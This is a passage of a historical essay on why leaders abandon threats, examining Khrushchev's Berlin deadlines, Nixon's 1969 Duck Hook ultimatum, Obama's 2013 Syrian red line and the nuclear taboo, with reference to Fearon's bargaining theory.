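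Nixon had to send bombers to carry out his ultimatum, but Khrushchev only had to sign a treaty. The West would probably have to fire first if there was to be any shooting. Any harm to Khrushchev from signing would come from the West's response.

Khrushchev thought at first that he could bear the consequences of carrying out his threat. Selvage, in *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, published Polish minutes of Khrushchev's conversation with the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, on the day of the speech. Khrushchev said he did not plan to approach the Western powers first and would simply stop observing the agreement on Berlin. He expected "some form of blockade" but said the Soviet bloc had enough food and would feed West Berlin as well. "War will not result from it," he said, because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States. He was speaking privately to an ally who would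 share the consequences, so this is fair evidence that he meant the threat when he made it.

But Khrushchev had not worked out the details of the ultimatum. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, concluded from Soviet archives that it was "ninety percent improvisation". The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not draft the treaties until Christmas Eve. By then Khrushchev had added an offer to negotiate, and he soon began to reassure the Americans in private. A Soviet intelligence officer in Washington passed Vice-President Nixon a note saying not to worry because there would be no war over Berlin. In January 1959 Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, told Eisenhower that Moscow did not want to fight over the city or make the West lose face.

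The Western governments rejected the demand and said they would stay in Berlin, but in February they offered a conference of foreign ministers. It opened in Geneva on 11 May 1959, with both German states attending as observers. According to a later CIA account of the crisis, the Soviet Union withdrew its deadline that month. The date, 27 May, passed during the conference.

Khrushchev explained himself to the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, in two meetings that June. The historian Hope Harrison translated the Soviet records for the same collection as Selvage. Khrushchev said that by inviting East Germany to Geneva the West had recognized it in practice, and that there was no need to kneel on the chest of an opponent you have thrown to the ground. He asked what he would lose by putting the matter off for a year or so, and answered "Nothing." He expected East Germans to begin to overtake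 West Germans in their standard of living in 1961, so he thought waiting would help him. Ulbricht agreed that a separate treaty would worsen a situation they were not ready for.

Khrushchev also admitted that he did not know whether he would ever sign the treaty. He called the treaty a "Damocles' sword, which we must hold over them". Paul Scholz, one of the East Germans, asked him not to name another date, because everyone in East Germany had expected something to happen on 27 May. Khrushchev agreed that day to leave the period open, but the next day he announced that the two German states would have eighteen months to agree. Gromyko had already told the West that it could keep its rights for one more year. The Western ministers saw both periods as new deadlines and called a recess.

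In July the Americans invited Khrushchev to the United States, apparently because of a misunderstanding among their officials. Eisenhower had wanted to see progress in Geneva first. When the two men met at Camp David in September, Khrushchev put off the deadline again. He had not obtained the free city or signed the treaty, but in ten months he had won a conference, a seat at it for East Germany and a visit to the American president.

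### The second deadline and the Wall

By the end of 1960 the East German economy was in trouble. In September West Germany had announced that it would end its trade agreement with East Germany, in retaliation for new restrictions on travel to West Berlin, and it became clear that East Germany depended on this trade for steel and other essential goods. Khrushchev told Ulbricht in November that the Soviet bloc would make up for any Western embargo, and promised him a separate treaty by the end of 1961. He repeated the threat to Kennedy in Vienna in early June 1961. According to a CIA weekly report (1961), speeches on 15 and 21 June made the deadline public.

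The West answered with threats of its own, as Iran did in 2026. In a television address on 25 July, Kennedy said that the United States would defend its rights in Berlin, by force if necessary, and asked Congress for more troops and money. In early August the Western powers and West Germany agreed to embargo the entire Eastern bloc if the Soviets or East Germans cut off West Berlin. George Kennan, an American ambassador who had long studied the Soviet Union, said in an interview on 11 August that he thought Khrushchev respected American strength and wanted a way out, according to Prologue Magazine.

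Khrushchev's allies were less willing to pay than he had promised Ulbricht. When the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, met in Moscow from 3 to 5 August, Gomułka warned that an embargo would hurt all of them. János Kádár of Hungary said that 30% of his country's trade was with the West, and a quarter of that with West Germany. The allies were willing to sign a treaty with East Germany but not to ruin their economies to support it. Khrushchev was surprised and scolded them for trading so much with the West.

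On the night of 12 to 13 August, East German forces closed the border around West Berlin and began to build the Wall. The CIA noted that Soviet leaders had long planned to seal this border as one consequence of the separate treaty. They had been reluctant to do it earlier because it would advertise the weakness of Ulbricht's regime and harm their negotiating position. Khrushchev thus carried out the part of his plan that kept East Germans in and left out the part that would have brought him into conflict with Western troops.

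Khrushchev offered at the Communist Party congress in Moscow on 17 October to withdraw the deadline if the Western powers showed they were ready to negotiate. In the same speech, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev addresses 22nd congress of Soviet Communist Party*, he announced that the Soviet Union would probably explode a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb that month. Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* describes the congress as a celebration of his triumph in Berlin. Ulbricht had apparently known for weeks that the treaty would not come. In September he wrote to Gomułka about the allies' determination to sign one "sometime yet in this century".

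Shortly after the speech, Khrushchev asked Gomułka what they would gain and lose by signing. The rough Polish notes list no gains, but they list a loss, a Western blockade that would hurt East Germany, Poland, Hungary and to a lesser extent Romania. When Ulbricht pressed him again in February 1962, Khrushchev said that closing the border had achieved "the maximum of what was possible". He still believed that a treaty would not lead to war, "but who can guarantee that?" He said nothing was pushing them towards a treaty. Before 13 August they had racked their brains over how to move forward, he said, and now the borders were closed.

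Khrushchev never signed the separate treaty. Four years after the first ultimatum, Time's *Berlin* reported that a message from him to Ulbricht did not mention it.

Khrushchev's retreat is an especially clear example of the calculation view. Between June and October 1961 the treaty became more expensive, because the West had agreed on an embargo and the Soviet Union's allies would not share the burden, and less useful, because the Wall had stopped the refugees. Selvage argues that fear of an embargo was one cause of the retreat, but cautions that Khrushchev may have dwelt on it because it would appeal to Gomułka, and that he had other reasons he might not have told Gomułka, such as worsening relations with China or a fear of Ulbricht's growing influence. Harrison's research suggests that Khrushchev also wanted to stop Ulbricht from gaining control of the access routes and starting a crisis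 of his own.

### Why make the threat at all?

If a leader drops a threat because it is not worth carrying out, we also have to explain why he made it, since he presumably calculated as carefully when he set the deadline as when he backed down. The usual answer is that he learned something later that he did not know at the start. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why this kind of ignorance can persist even when both sides would gain by ending it.

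Fearon began with the puzzle of why rational leaders go to war. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the $100. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. Since fighting always costs something, there should be a deal that both sides prefer to war, and rational leaders should find it.

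They may miss it because neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. Now suppose the first state must make a single demand, and there is a three in four chance that war would cost the second state $20 and a one in four chance that it would cost only $5. The second state will concede up to $70 if war would cost it $20, but only up to $55 if war would cost it $5. The first state can ask for $55 and be sure of getting it. If it asks for $70, it gets that three times in four and otherwise fights a war worth $30 to it, which averages $60. So it asks for $70, knowing that there is a 25% chance of refusal.

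The first state could ask the second how much it is willing to suffer, but it would have no reason to believe the answer, because any state, however weak, would claim to be ready to fight if that won it a better deal. Fearon's main example is the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such statements had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To convince the other side, a government has to do something that a less determined one would not, such as mobilizing troops. Fearon points out that this may increase the risk of war.

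In Fearon's model the state that resists goes to war, so nobody drops a threat. In the earlier example the threatener can stop, but Fearon's argument implies a limit on how often he can do so. Brittle targets want to pass for tough ones. If they know that he always gives up after a refusal, they will all refuse. A refusal will then leave the chance that he is facing a brittle target at 60%, and punishing will be worthwhile again. But if he always punishes, all the brittle targets will give in, and he will be punishing only the tough ones, which is useless.

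In the stable outcome, the threatener punishes some refusals and lets others go. A brittle target loses 10 by giving in. If it refuses and is punished, it loses 12 from the punishment and then the land as well, 22 in all. Refusing and giving in therefore lose it the same on average when the chance of punishment is 10 in 22, or about 45%. At that point about 27 of the 60 brittle targets hold out. They make up 40% of those who refuse, so punishing brings in 4 on average and costs 4. The threatener then does equally well whether or not it punishes, and it carries out about 45% of the threats that targets refuse. Calculating leaders can therefore drop many threats, but if they dropped all of them, nobody would give in.

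Fearon's answer covers only part of what happened over Berlin. Khrushchev could not be sure how firm the Western governments would be, and he guessed wrong. He told Gomułka that Charles de Gaulle, the French president, would not actively support West Germany, but France took the hardest line of all. He could, however, have found out how weak his own bloc was. According to Zubok, Soviet economic planners knew that living standards in East Germany would fall sharply without Soviet subsidies. Khrushchev could have learned this from them in 1958, and he could have asked his allies before promising Ulbricht their help. Fearon limits his theory to leaders who lack information and excludes those who have it and misjudge it. Selvage attributes Khrushchev's mistake about his bloc to a romantic faith in the socialist economies.

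Another answer is that Khrushchev did not need the treaty to be worth signing, because he was gaining a lot from the threat alone. That fits his remark about the sword of Damocles and the reassurances he sent to Washington. But if he had never decided whether to sign, signing did not stop being worthwhile at some point in 1961. He decided against it only when he had to choose.

### What would count against this view

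A historian who knows that a leader backed down can always find some drawback to carrying out the threat, so this explanation is testable only if we limit which considerations we include. If we include Laird's disapproval and a horror of killing civilians, the explanation will fit every dropped threat. We should include only the effect of the punishment on the target, the damage that the target and its allies could do in return, and the other ways of settling the dispute.

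This explanation would be weaker if none of these had changed between the threat and the retreat, or if papers from before the decision showed that the leader still expected the punishment to work with consequences he could accept. Berlin fits well on the first point, because Khrushchev could name what had changed. The 1969 case fits less well. Laird had doubted the value of such threats since February, and Nixon's staff could have worked out in July how often the November weather would let aircraft bomb bridges. On the second point, the record of 27 September shows Nixon eager to strike, and no paper from the following days shows him changing his estimate of what the bombing would achieve.

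Even private explanations need checking. Khrushchev told Gomułka that the Americans had asked him to wait four to six weeks while they prepared a position, and Gromyko said in the same conversation that the Americans were ready to recognize Germany's borders. Selvage checked these claims against the American documents declassified by then and found neither the request nor the offer. Both men were at least exaggerating what the talks had gained, as people who need an excuse would. Khrushchev's talk of an embargo may also have been an excuse, though he had better grounds for it.

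A single case can prove little. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same applies to a leader who could reasonably have gone either way. It is more useful to compare one leader's choices as the advantages and drawbacks change. North Vietnam launched a large offensive in the spring of 1972, so holding back had much worse consequences for Nixon than in 1969, and he ordered the kind of air attacks that the Duck Hook planners had designed.

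## Second explanation: others stood in the way

In a television interview in April 1988, Nixon called his 1969 decision against Duck Hook the worst of his presidency and claimed that the offensive would have brought peace in 1969. Ambrose, who was working on Nixon's biography, remarked in a lecture that autumn that Nixon did not explain how (*Nixon and Vietnam*, 1988). Nixon did explain why he held back. He said that antiwar protest at home had undercut his ultimatum. In this view, a leader means his threat to the end and would carry it out if his ministers, allies, legislature or voters let him.

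Other people can stop a leader by taking away his power to act. A legislature that must approve a war has this kind of veto, and so does an ally whose bases the bombers need. If either refuses, the leader can't strike, even if he still wants to. People without a veto can punish him afterwards by resigning in protest, demonstrating or voting him out. He can still strike, but he may expect their anger to be worse for him than backing down.

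The threat game shows how fear of voters differs from a veto. The threatener with a reputation of 6 at stake got −6 by backing down and −4 by punishing, so he punished. If his voters would penalize him another 3 for the violence, punishing brings him −7, and he backs down. Under a veto he also backs down, but he would still prefer to punish. If punishing would also win him something worth 5, the leader who feared his voters punishes, because −2 is better than −6, while the leader who faces a veto still cannot. So one way to tell which obstacle a leader faced is to look at what he did when more was at stake.

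Anticipated anger is close to the calculation view, because the leader weighs it along with the other drawbacks. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the leader would still have stopped if nobody at home had objected. If the leader would have stopped anyway because the bombing was going to fail, the objectors made no difference. Objectors may also have mattered only because they were right about the bombing. A minister who persuades a leader that it won't work is acting as an adviser, so the case belongs under the calculation view even if the minister also hated the plan.

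### Laird and Rogers

Neither Laird nor Rogers had a veto over Duck Hook. According to the National Security Archive (2023), Laird, the defence secretary, wrote in April that he had "serious reservations" about the feint of mining Haiphong, and Nixon ordered it anyway. In October Kissinger refused Laird's request to postpone the alert and also tried to keep him out of the planning. Laird probably never saw the October version of Duck Hook, which is why he criticised the Joint Chiefs' plan instead.

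Much of that critique was about whether bombing would work. Laird cited a CIA analysis that closing the ports would disrupt North Vietnam only temporarily, because it could use up its reserves and import goods overland. Sinking foreign ships might lead to a confrontation with the Soviet Union. All this was advice, but Laird also warned of a "devastating" public reaction if American casualties grew, and thought demonstrations would be worse if Washington could not point to a North Vietnamese provocation. According to Newser's *New Releases Show How Vietnam Weighed on Nixon*, an October memo from Laird, evidently the same one, mentioned "seemingly rising levels of discontent" and urged Nixon to act in a way that would keep the public's support.

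The best evidence of how Nixon took the two men's opposition is the diary of Haldeman, by now his chief of staff. In his entry for 9 October (Nixon Library, *October 9, 1969*), Haldeman wrote that the president was still pondering. Nixon had not ruled out "Kissinger's plan", but he now thought the "Laird-Rogers plan" was possible, which he had not thought a month before. The entry does not spell out the Laird-Rogers plan, though Haldeman contrasted Kissinger's with "some period of withdrawals". The low casualty rate had changed Nixon's mind. Time's *Strike Against the War*, published that month, gave the latest weekly count of American dead as 64, the lowest in nearly three years.

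So Laird and Rogers did not block Nixon. They offered him an alternative that he had disliked, and events in the South made it look better. They could still have hurt him by dissenting openly. Haldeman (1969) recorded in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* that on 14 October Kissinger could not get Rogers to agree to keep quiet, and that Rogers had "Laird unhooked too". Nixon would have had a harder time keeping public support if he had bombed Hanoi while his secretaries of state and defence made their disagreement known. But the diary does not show him giving this as a reason for dropping the threat.

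### Three months of support, eight months of bombing

When Nixon sent his ultimatum in July, the antiwar movement was fairly quiet. Over the summer its organizers planned a Moratorium for 15 October, when people would leave work or class to protest in their own towns. *Public Opinion Nixon and the Vietnam War*, an encyclopedia entry from American Foreign Relations, puts the turnout at more than two million people in some 200 cities. Most of the events were dignified marches and vigils, and many participants were middle-class adults. Averell Harriman, who had been Johnson's chief negotiator in Paris, took part. The organizers promised another protest every month until the war ended. The next, combined with a march called the Mobilization, brought half a million people to Washington on 15 November, according to The Nation's *Nixon and the 1969 Vietnam Moratorium*. To carry out his threat, Nixon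 would have had to begin bombing between the two protests.

In public Nixon claimed not to care about the protests, saying in September that "under no circumstances will I be affected whatever by it" (The Nation, *Why Bother Protesting When the President Doesn't Care?*). He spoke quite differently in private, though at first the protests made him keener to strike. On 27 September he and Kissinger agreed that gradual withdrawal, the "long route", could not work. Nixon thought one reason was that "the doves and the public" were making it impossible (Office of the Historian, *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant*). He therefore wanted to make the "tough move" before 15 October. He also recalled Laird's forecast that public support would be relatively high for three months after an attack.

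By 9 October Nixon expected Kissinger's plan to take six to eight months and, in Haldeman's words, "fears can't hold the country that long". If the bombing had started in early November, Laird's three months would have run out in early February, and the campaign would have lasted until some time between May and July. Nixon expressed this fear of public anger in private, before the decision, to a man he had no need to impress, which makes it stronger evidence than anything he said later. It also suggests that the Moratorium, still six days away, mattered less than his general sense of how long Americans would put up with a bigger war.

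### Nixon's own claim

In his 1978 memoirs, Nixon wrote that the antiwar controversy had probably destroyed the credibility of his ultimatum. He had made a similar argument at the time. On the same day as the call with Kissinger, Haldeman noted, Nixon told Republican leaders that the October protesters were prolonging the war, because the only hope for negotiation was to convince Hanoi that "we are ready to stay with it". Hanoi was certainly paying attention to the protests. On 14 October North Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Van Dong, released a letter to the American people supporting the Moratorium, and the White House rushed the vice-president, Spiro Agnew, in front of the cameras to denounce it.

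But a loss of credibility helps explain why Hanoi refused, not why Nixon then dropped the threat, since a leader whom nobody believes can still order the bombing. The timing also gives Nixon's claim little support. Thuy had rejected the American terms on 4 August, and Nixon had weakened the threat himself by announcing troop withdrawals.

A better version of his argument is that protest reduced what bombing could achieve, as well as making it more unpopular. If Hanoi's leaders thought that American protesters would force an end to the bombing within months, they had a good reason to sit through it. Burr and Kimball include this among their reasons. This version would fit the calculation view, because the protesters would be affecting the target's behaviour.

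Nixon may also have made the claim to excuse himself. Haldeman wrote that on 9 October the president considered and ruled out "the dramatic cop-out blaming the dove Senators". He said it would be "a great way out for him, but terrible for the country". So Nixon knew while he was deciding that his opponents could serve as an excuse. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later described his book on the war as a defence of his conduct and an attempt to blame his critics.

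Historians accept Nixon's claim to different degrees. Ambrose goes furthest, in a lecture that reported Nixon's belief that the Moratorium had undercut the ultimatum and concluded that Nixon had let policy be made in the streets after swearing not to. The lecture is a weak authority, however. Ambrose gave no source for this, and he described Duck Hook as a plan to declare war and occupy Hanoi, which is far more than the October papers proposed. He also said Kissinger led the advisers who warned Nixon against escalating on the eve of the protests, but on 9 October Kissinger was worried that Nixon had turned against his plan. Kansas State University, which hosts the text, warns that Ambrose used other authors' passages without proper attribution in several books. Ambrose also recorded that Nixon asked Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on guerrilla war, about escalating, and that Thompson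 said it would cause a worldwide furore without improving South Vietnam's chances of surviving.

The encyclopedia entry is more cautious, saying that support for the Moratorium was "not the only reason" but "weighed heavily". PBS's documentary *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023) goes further, and the National Security Archive's announcement of it says that the movement "forced" Nixon to abandon his plans. But two men who worked in Nixon's White House disagree with each other in the film. Morton Halperin, then on Kissinger's staff, recalled thinking early in 1969 that escalation was infeasible because "the country wouldn't stand for it". Stephen Bull, a presidential aide, thought Nixon had been bluffing and "wasn't going to do anything". If Bull was right, nobody had to stop Nixon. Bull went on to mention nuclear weapons, and he may have been right about those, but the call of 27 September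 is good evidence that Nixon meant the conventional threat.

"Forced" is too strong, because it implies that the protesters had something like a veto, and they didn't. Their effect on Nixon's other policies was also mixed. On the eve of the Moratorium, when its momentum was "tremendous and broad-based", he told Haldeman that concessions did no good and that he would make no more.

### What Americans would have put up with

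Congress wasn't going to stop Nixon either. Time reported that 109 members of the House had sponsored a vague resolution in favour of eventual disengagement, and that two Republicans wanted to repeal the 1964 resolution under which Johnson had escalated the war. None of the outright antiwar measures had a chance of passing.

Nixon polled better than he had feared. On 31 October, two weeks after the largest protest of the war, Haldeman wrote that the president was very pleased with a coming Gallup poll in which 58% approved of his handling of Vietnam. In a televised speech on 3 November, two days after the deadline lapsed, Nixon rejected immediate withdrawal, offered no new concession, blamed Hanoi for the deadlock and asked for the support of "the great silent majority". In a Gallup telephone poll that night, about three-quarters of those who had heard the speech approved of it, and his general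 approval rating rose by roughly ten points over the next two weeks. Ambrose thought the speech showed, at least temporarily, that support for Nixon's policies was greater than most people imagined.

The people who approved in these polls had heard a promise to bring American troops home gradually while the South Vietnamese took over the fighting, but not that the Navy was about to mine Haiphong or that the operation might last until summer. Their approval therefore doesn't show that Nixon misjudged the country and could have bombed after all. The polls also came after he had shelved the plan, so he could not have used them to decide.

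Later events are more informative. In the spring of 1970 Nixon sent troops into Cambodia. Protests followed, and at their height National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University. The protests led Nixon to promise on television that the troops would be out within weeks. Public anger did not prevent the operation but shortened it, as he had feared would happen with Duck Hook. By the time he bombed the North and mined Haiphong in 1972, few American soldiers were left to be killed, and Hanoi had supplied the provocation that Laird had found missing in 1969. Haldeman had guessed as early as 9 October 1969 that Nixon would wait, and that if Hanoi escalated heavily, its "bad faith" would bring the public to support mining and heavy retaliation. Nixon acted once the stakes were higher, so the obstacle in 1969 was the public anger he anticipated.

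### The Syrian red line

Barack Obama's case looks at first more like a veto, because he did ask Congress for permission. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had been fighting an uprising since 2011 and had a large stock of chemical weapons. At a press conference on 20 August 2012, Obama said that a "red line" for him would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus and have enormous consequences. It was a deterrent threat with no deadline or stated punishment.

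In June 2013 the White House announced that Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and that it would give the rebels military support. On 21 August rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, including more than 400 children. The British and French governments could confirm only several hundred deaths.

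Obama prepared to fire missiles within days, together with Britain and France. On 29 August David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked the House of Commons to accept in principle that a military response might be needed. It refused by 285 votes to 272. The motion promised a second vote before any British strike, but Cameron said he understood what Parliament wanted and would act accordingly. The French remained ready. On the evening of 30 August Obama walked in the White House grounds with his chief of staff, then told his surprised aides that he wanted to go to Congress. The next day he announced that he had decided to strike and believed he had the authority to do it alone, but would ask Congress anyway.

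Congress was in recess until 9 September. A Senate committee approved the strike by 10 votes to 7, but newspaper counts suggested that the House would reject it, and polls showed that more Americans opposed it than supported it. That week Antony Blinken, Obama's deputy national security adviser, said that the president neither wanted nor intended to use his authority without Congress behind him.

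A way out appeared on 9 September, when a reporter in London asked the secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed that Syria put its weapons under international control, and Syria welcomed the idea. Obama and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had discussed something similar a few days before. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and on 14 September Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a timetable for removing the weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these chemicals left the country in June 2014.

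The attacks continued, and international investigators later found that government helicopters had dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns from 2014. Syria could keep chlorine because it has ordinary industrial uses, although the convention forbids using it as a weapon. Inspectors never accepted that Syria had declared everything else. On 4 April 2017 an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later Donald Trump, who had been president for eleven weeks, had 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airbase without asking Congress for approval.

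### Obama's defence and his critics

In 2016 Obama told Jeffrey Goldberg of *The Atlantic* that he was proud of holding back. He cited the United Nations inspectors still in Damascus, Cameron's lost vote, and his belief that a president's power to use force was broad but limited. He said the most important reason was that missiles could damage Assad without eliminating the chemical weapons, and Assad would then have survived and boasted of defying the United States. He called dropping bombs to prove that you are willing to drop bombs "just about the worst reason to use force".

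By Obama's own ranking, the calculation view explains his choice best. But he ranked his reasons three years later, when he could point to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and leaders would rather credit their judgement than admit they lacked votes. The inspectors left Syria on 31 August, so their presence was no longer a reason to wait when he went to Congress that day. He also announced that day that he had decided to strike, which seems unlikely if he thought an attack was pointless.

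Obama had not always let Congress stop him from using force. In 2011 he joined the bombing of Libya without its authorization, and he carried on after the House voted against granting it. Trump struck Syria alone in 2017, and he struck again with France and Britain in April 2018, after another chemical attack. Theresa May, Cameron's successor, did not ask the Commons first. If Blinken described Obama's intentions correctly, Obama gave Congress a veto in 2013 by promising to abide by its answer. A commitment device usually makes it harder for a leader to back down, but this promise made it harder for Obama to go ahead. He probably made it because, with the British out and the public against him, he expected to take the blame alone if the attack went badly. In that case, the veto was his way of dealing with the anger he anticipated.

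His critics, among them his former defence secretary Leon Panetta, argued that a president who draws a red line has to enforce it. They also disliked the agreement. It made Assad a partner whose cooperation Washington needed and left him free to kill with ordinary weapons, which caused the great majority of the war's deaths. It also failed to remove all his sarin, as the later attacks showed. But the 2017 strike supports Obama's doubts about missiles. Syrian aircraft were using the base again within about a day, and a year later another attack provoked a second strike. Critics can fairly reply that a larger strike in 2013 might have frightened Assad more.

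Whether Obama dropped his threat depends on the date. On 31 August he postponed carrying it out and got nothing in return. By 14 September he had traded it for a concession, and since the final outcome counts, the Syrian case belongs with the trades. The concession was partial. Obama had warned Assad in 2012 not to use or move his chemical weapons, and the deal removed most of them but did not permanently end their use. The Russian offer came nine days after he paused, so it can't explain the pause.

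The critical risk may explain why Assad gave up anything when Obama seemed about to lose his vote. If losing the declared stockpile was a fifth as bad for Assad as an American attack in the middle of a civil war, giving it up made sense as long as he saw more than a one in five chance that Obama would still attack.

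## Third explanation: they could not accept the punishment itself

A leader can also drop a threat because he finds the punishment itself unacceptable. He may expect it to work and have public support, yet still be unwilling to order it. Scholars have debated this mostly in relation to nuclear weapons. No government has used one in war since August 1945, although the United States has since fought long wars against countries that had none.

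In the threat game, revulsion could be one more drawback, like the anger of voters, which a big enough gain would outweigh. Or it could rule the act out however large the gain, as the word "taboo" suggests. As with voters and vetoes, we can tell which by seeing what the leader does when the stakes rise.

### The taboo as Tannenwald describes it

Nina Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) defines the nuclear taboo as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". She means the belief that first use would be wrong, not the record of non-use, which the taboo is meant to explain. Its core is the intuition that killing noncombatants and causing disproportionate destruction are wrong. She calls the taboo a "bright line" because it covers every nuclear weapon, so a small bomb on a mountain pass breaks it just as a large one on a city does. The taboo is not a law. In 1996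 the World Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

Few people felt this way in 1945. In a survey shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. Tannenwald traces the change to a worldwide protest movement, Soviet campaigns to discredit weapons that gave the Americans an advantage, the scruples of individual leaders, and the habit of non-use, which slowly became an obligation. American governments resisted much of this change. In the 1950s, Eisenhower's secretary of state and the chairman of his Joint Chiefs both expected smaller nuclear weapons to be treated as ordinary weapons. This resistance is one of her main reasons for rejecting the view that the taboo is just a rule that suited the powerful.

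### How it could restrain someone who does not share it

Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, found that the taboo affected Johnson's and Nixon's governments differently. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had decided early on that the United States should never use nuclear weapons first. Johnson's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, made an exception only for a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser until 1966, believed that both men would have resigned if Johnson had asked for a decision to use the bomb in Vietnam.

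Johnson's officials did not even want anyone to study the use of nuclear weapons. In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops besieged about 6,000 American Marines at Khe Sanh, and the American commander, William Westmoreland, began to convene a secret group to look at nuclear options. Officials in Washington stopped it almost at once. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, apologized to Johnson for having raised the subject with the generals. Tannenwald attributes this to a taboo, since officials forbade even analysis. But the White House also feared that the study would leak, and a government with no moral objection might have stopped it for that reason.

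She thinks Nixon probably did not believe that using nuclear weapons was wrong. The taboo constrained him because other people believed it was. Nixon wrote that before his inauguration he considered a nuclear strike or bombing the dikes to end the war quickly. He was drawn to these options but decided against them because he expected the uproar at home and abroad to damage his foreign policy on all fronts.

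A president also needs officials who are willing to prepare the options. Ellsberg, who directed a study of Vietnam options for Kissinger in late 1968, refused to include tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. Two scientists who reviewed nuclear target folders in 1969 asked a friend of Kissinger's to discourage the planning. Haig, who worried that such scruples weakened deterrence, wrote in 1992 that the moral argument against these weapons "took on the force of religious belief".

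This explanation is close to the view that others stood in Nixon's way, but the objection is different. Nixon feared that Americans would tire of a long conventional campaign, whereas he expected a nuclear strike to cause outrage even if it was quick and successful. Tannenwald asks what he would have done if he could have used nuclear weapons secretly, as he secretly bombed Cambodia, and sees little reason to think he would have refrained. Nobody can check this, but if she is right, Nixon feared other people's taboo against nuclear weapons and did not share it.

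### Truman's remark of 30 November 1950

In late November 1950 Chinese troops attacked the United Nations forces in Korea and drove them back. At a press conference on 30 November, Truman said he would take whatever steps the military situation required. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1950), he answered, "That includes every weapon that we have." Asked whether he was actively considering its use, he said there had always been active consideration. He added that he did not want it used, because it was a terrible weapon that should not be used on "innocent men, women, and children". A few questions later he said that the commander in the field, General Douglas MacArthur, would have charge of the weapon.

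Two hours later, according to *The Charlotte News*, the White House explained that only the president could order the use of the bomb, and that Truman had given no such order. This took back his suggestion that a general might decide, but not his remark about considering the bomb's use. The White House said that consideration of any weapon "is always implicit in the very possession of that weapon".

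The remark shows a president recoiling from a punishment almost as soon as he had mentioned it, though it was not an ultimatum, since Truman set no demand or deadline. He had ordered both atomic bombings in 1945. The day after the second, on Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombings and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible", so his aversion seems to have come from seeing what the bomb had done. But he was averse to killing civilians, and not clearly to every nuclear weapon. When a reporter asked whether the targets would be military or civilian, he left that to "the military people". The bright line against using the bomb was not yet clear to everyone in 1950. Congress was split over the remark, and Senator Owen Brewster of Maine urged using the bomb against troops and ammunition dumps.

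### What Nixon and his advisers said

Laird, who called the idea of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam laughable, also told Burr in 2005 that he had said to Kissinger at the time, "just forget it". If he remembered correctly after 36 years, the defence secretary had flatly opposed the idea. But this is weak evidence of moral revulsion, because Laird's stated reason was that nuclear weapons were not relevant in Vietnam. He may have dismissed the idea so curtly because it was taboo, or because he thought it was stupid.

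The Duck Hook planners aimed to stop short of "the total destruction of the country or the regime", a phrase Burr and Kimball quote, because they feared Soviet or Chinese intervention. That was a strategic calculation rather than a moral scruple, and the planners were ready to breach the levees.

Kissinger's aides seem to have reacted differently to nuclear weapons than to the rest of the plan. One told an interviewer that the whole exercise had been "very cool and amoral", and judged the attack only by its effectiveness. Another recalled that when Kissinger spoke of possibly using a nuclear device on a railway pass, the group was in "a mild state of shock". The staff still listed nuclear strikes among the president's options in the paper of 13 September.

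In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam's offensive threatened to defeat the South. On 25 April a White House tape recorded Nixon telling Kissinger that they ought to take out the dikes and asking whether that would drown people. Kissinger said it would drown about 200,000. Nixon answered that he would "rather use the nuclear bomb". Kissinger thought that "would just be too much". Nixon asked whether the bomb bothered Kissinger and told him to think big.

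The bomb was not unthinkable for Nixon, since he brought it up himself. He also seemed to recoil from drowning 200,000 people. Kissinger didn't explain why the bomb would be too much, so his objection could have been moral, political or both. Burr and Kimball think Nixon gave up the idea because Kissinger and others had misgivings, which he may have privately shared. Tannenwald thinks Nixon was venting his frustration and that nuclear use was never a real possibility.

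Nixon's other remarks from these weeks favour her reading. According to Haldeman's diary, on 2 May he chose mining the ports and wider bombing over the nuclear option. On 5 May he told Kissinger that they disagreed only about civilians, and that he didn't "give a damn" about them. Kissinger replied that he was concerned because he did not want the world "mobilized against you as a butcher". This is a strong example of a norm influencing people who do not share it. Neither man said that killing civilians was wrong, but Kissinger wanted to avoid it because the rest of the world thought it was.

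On 8 May Nixon told the National Security Council that the United States was "obviously" not going to use nuclear weapons, but should "leave it hanging over them". By then the nuclear threat was a bluff. Nixon did not say why nuclear use was obviously out of the question.

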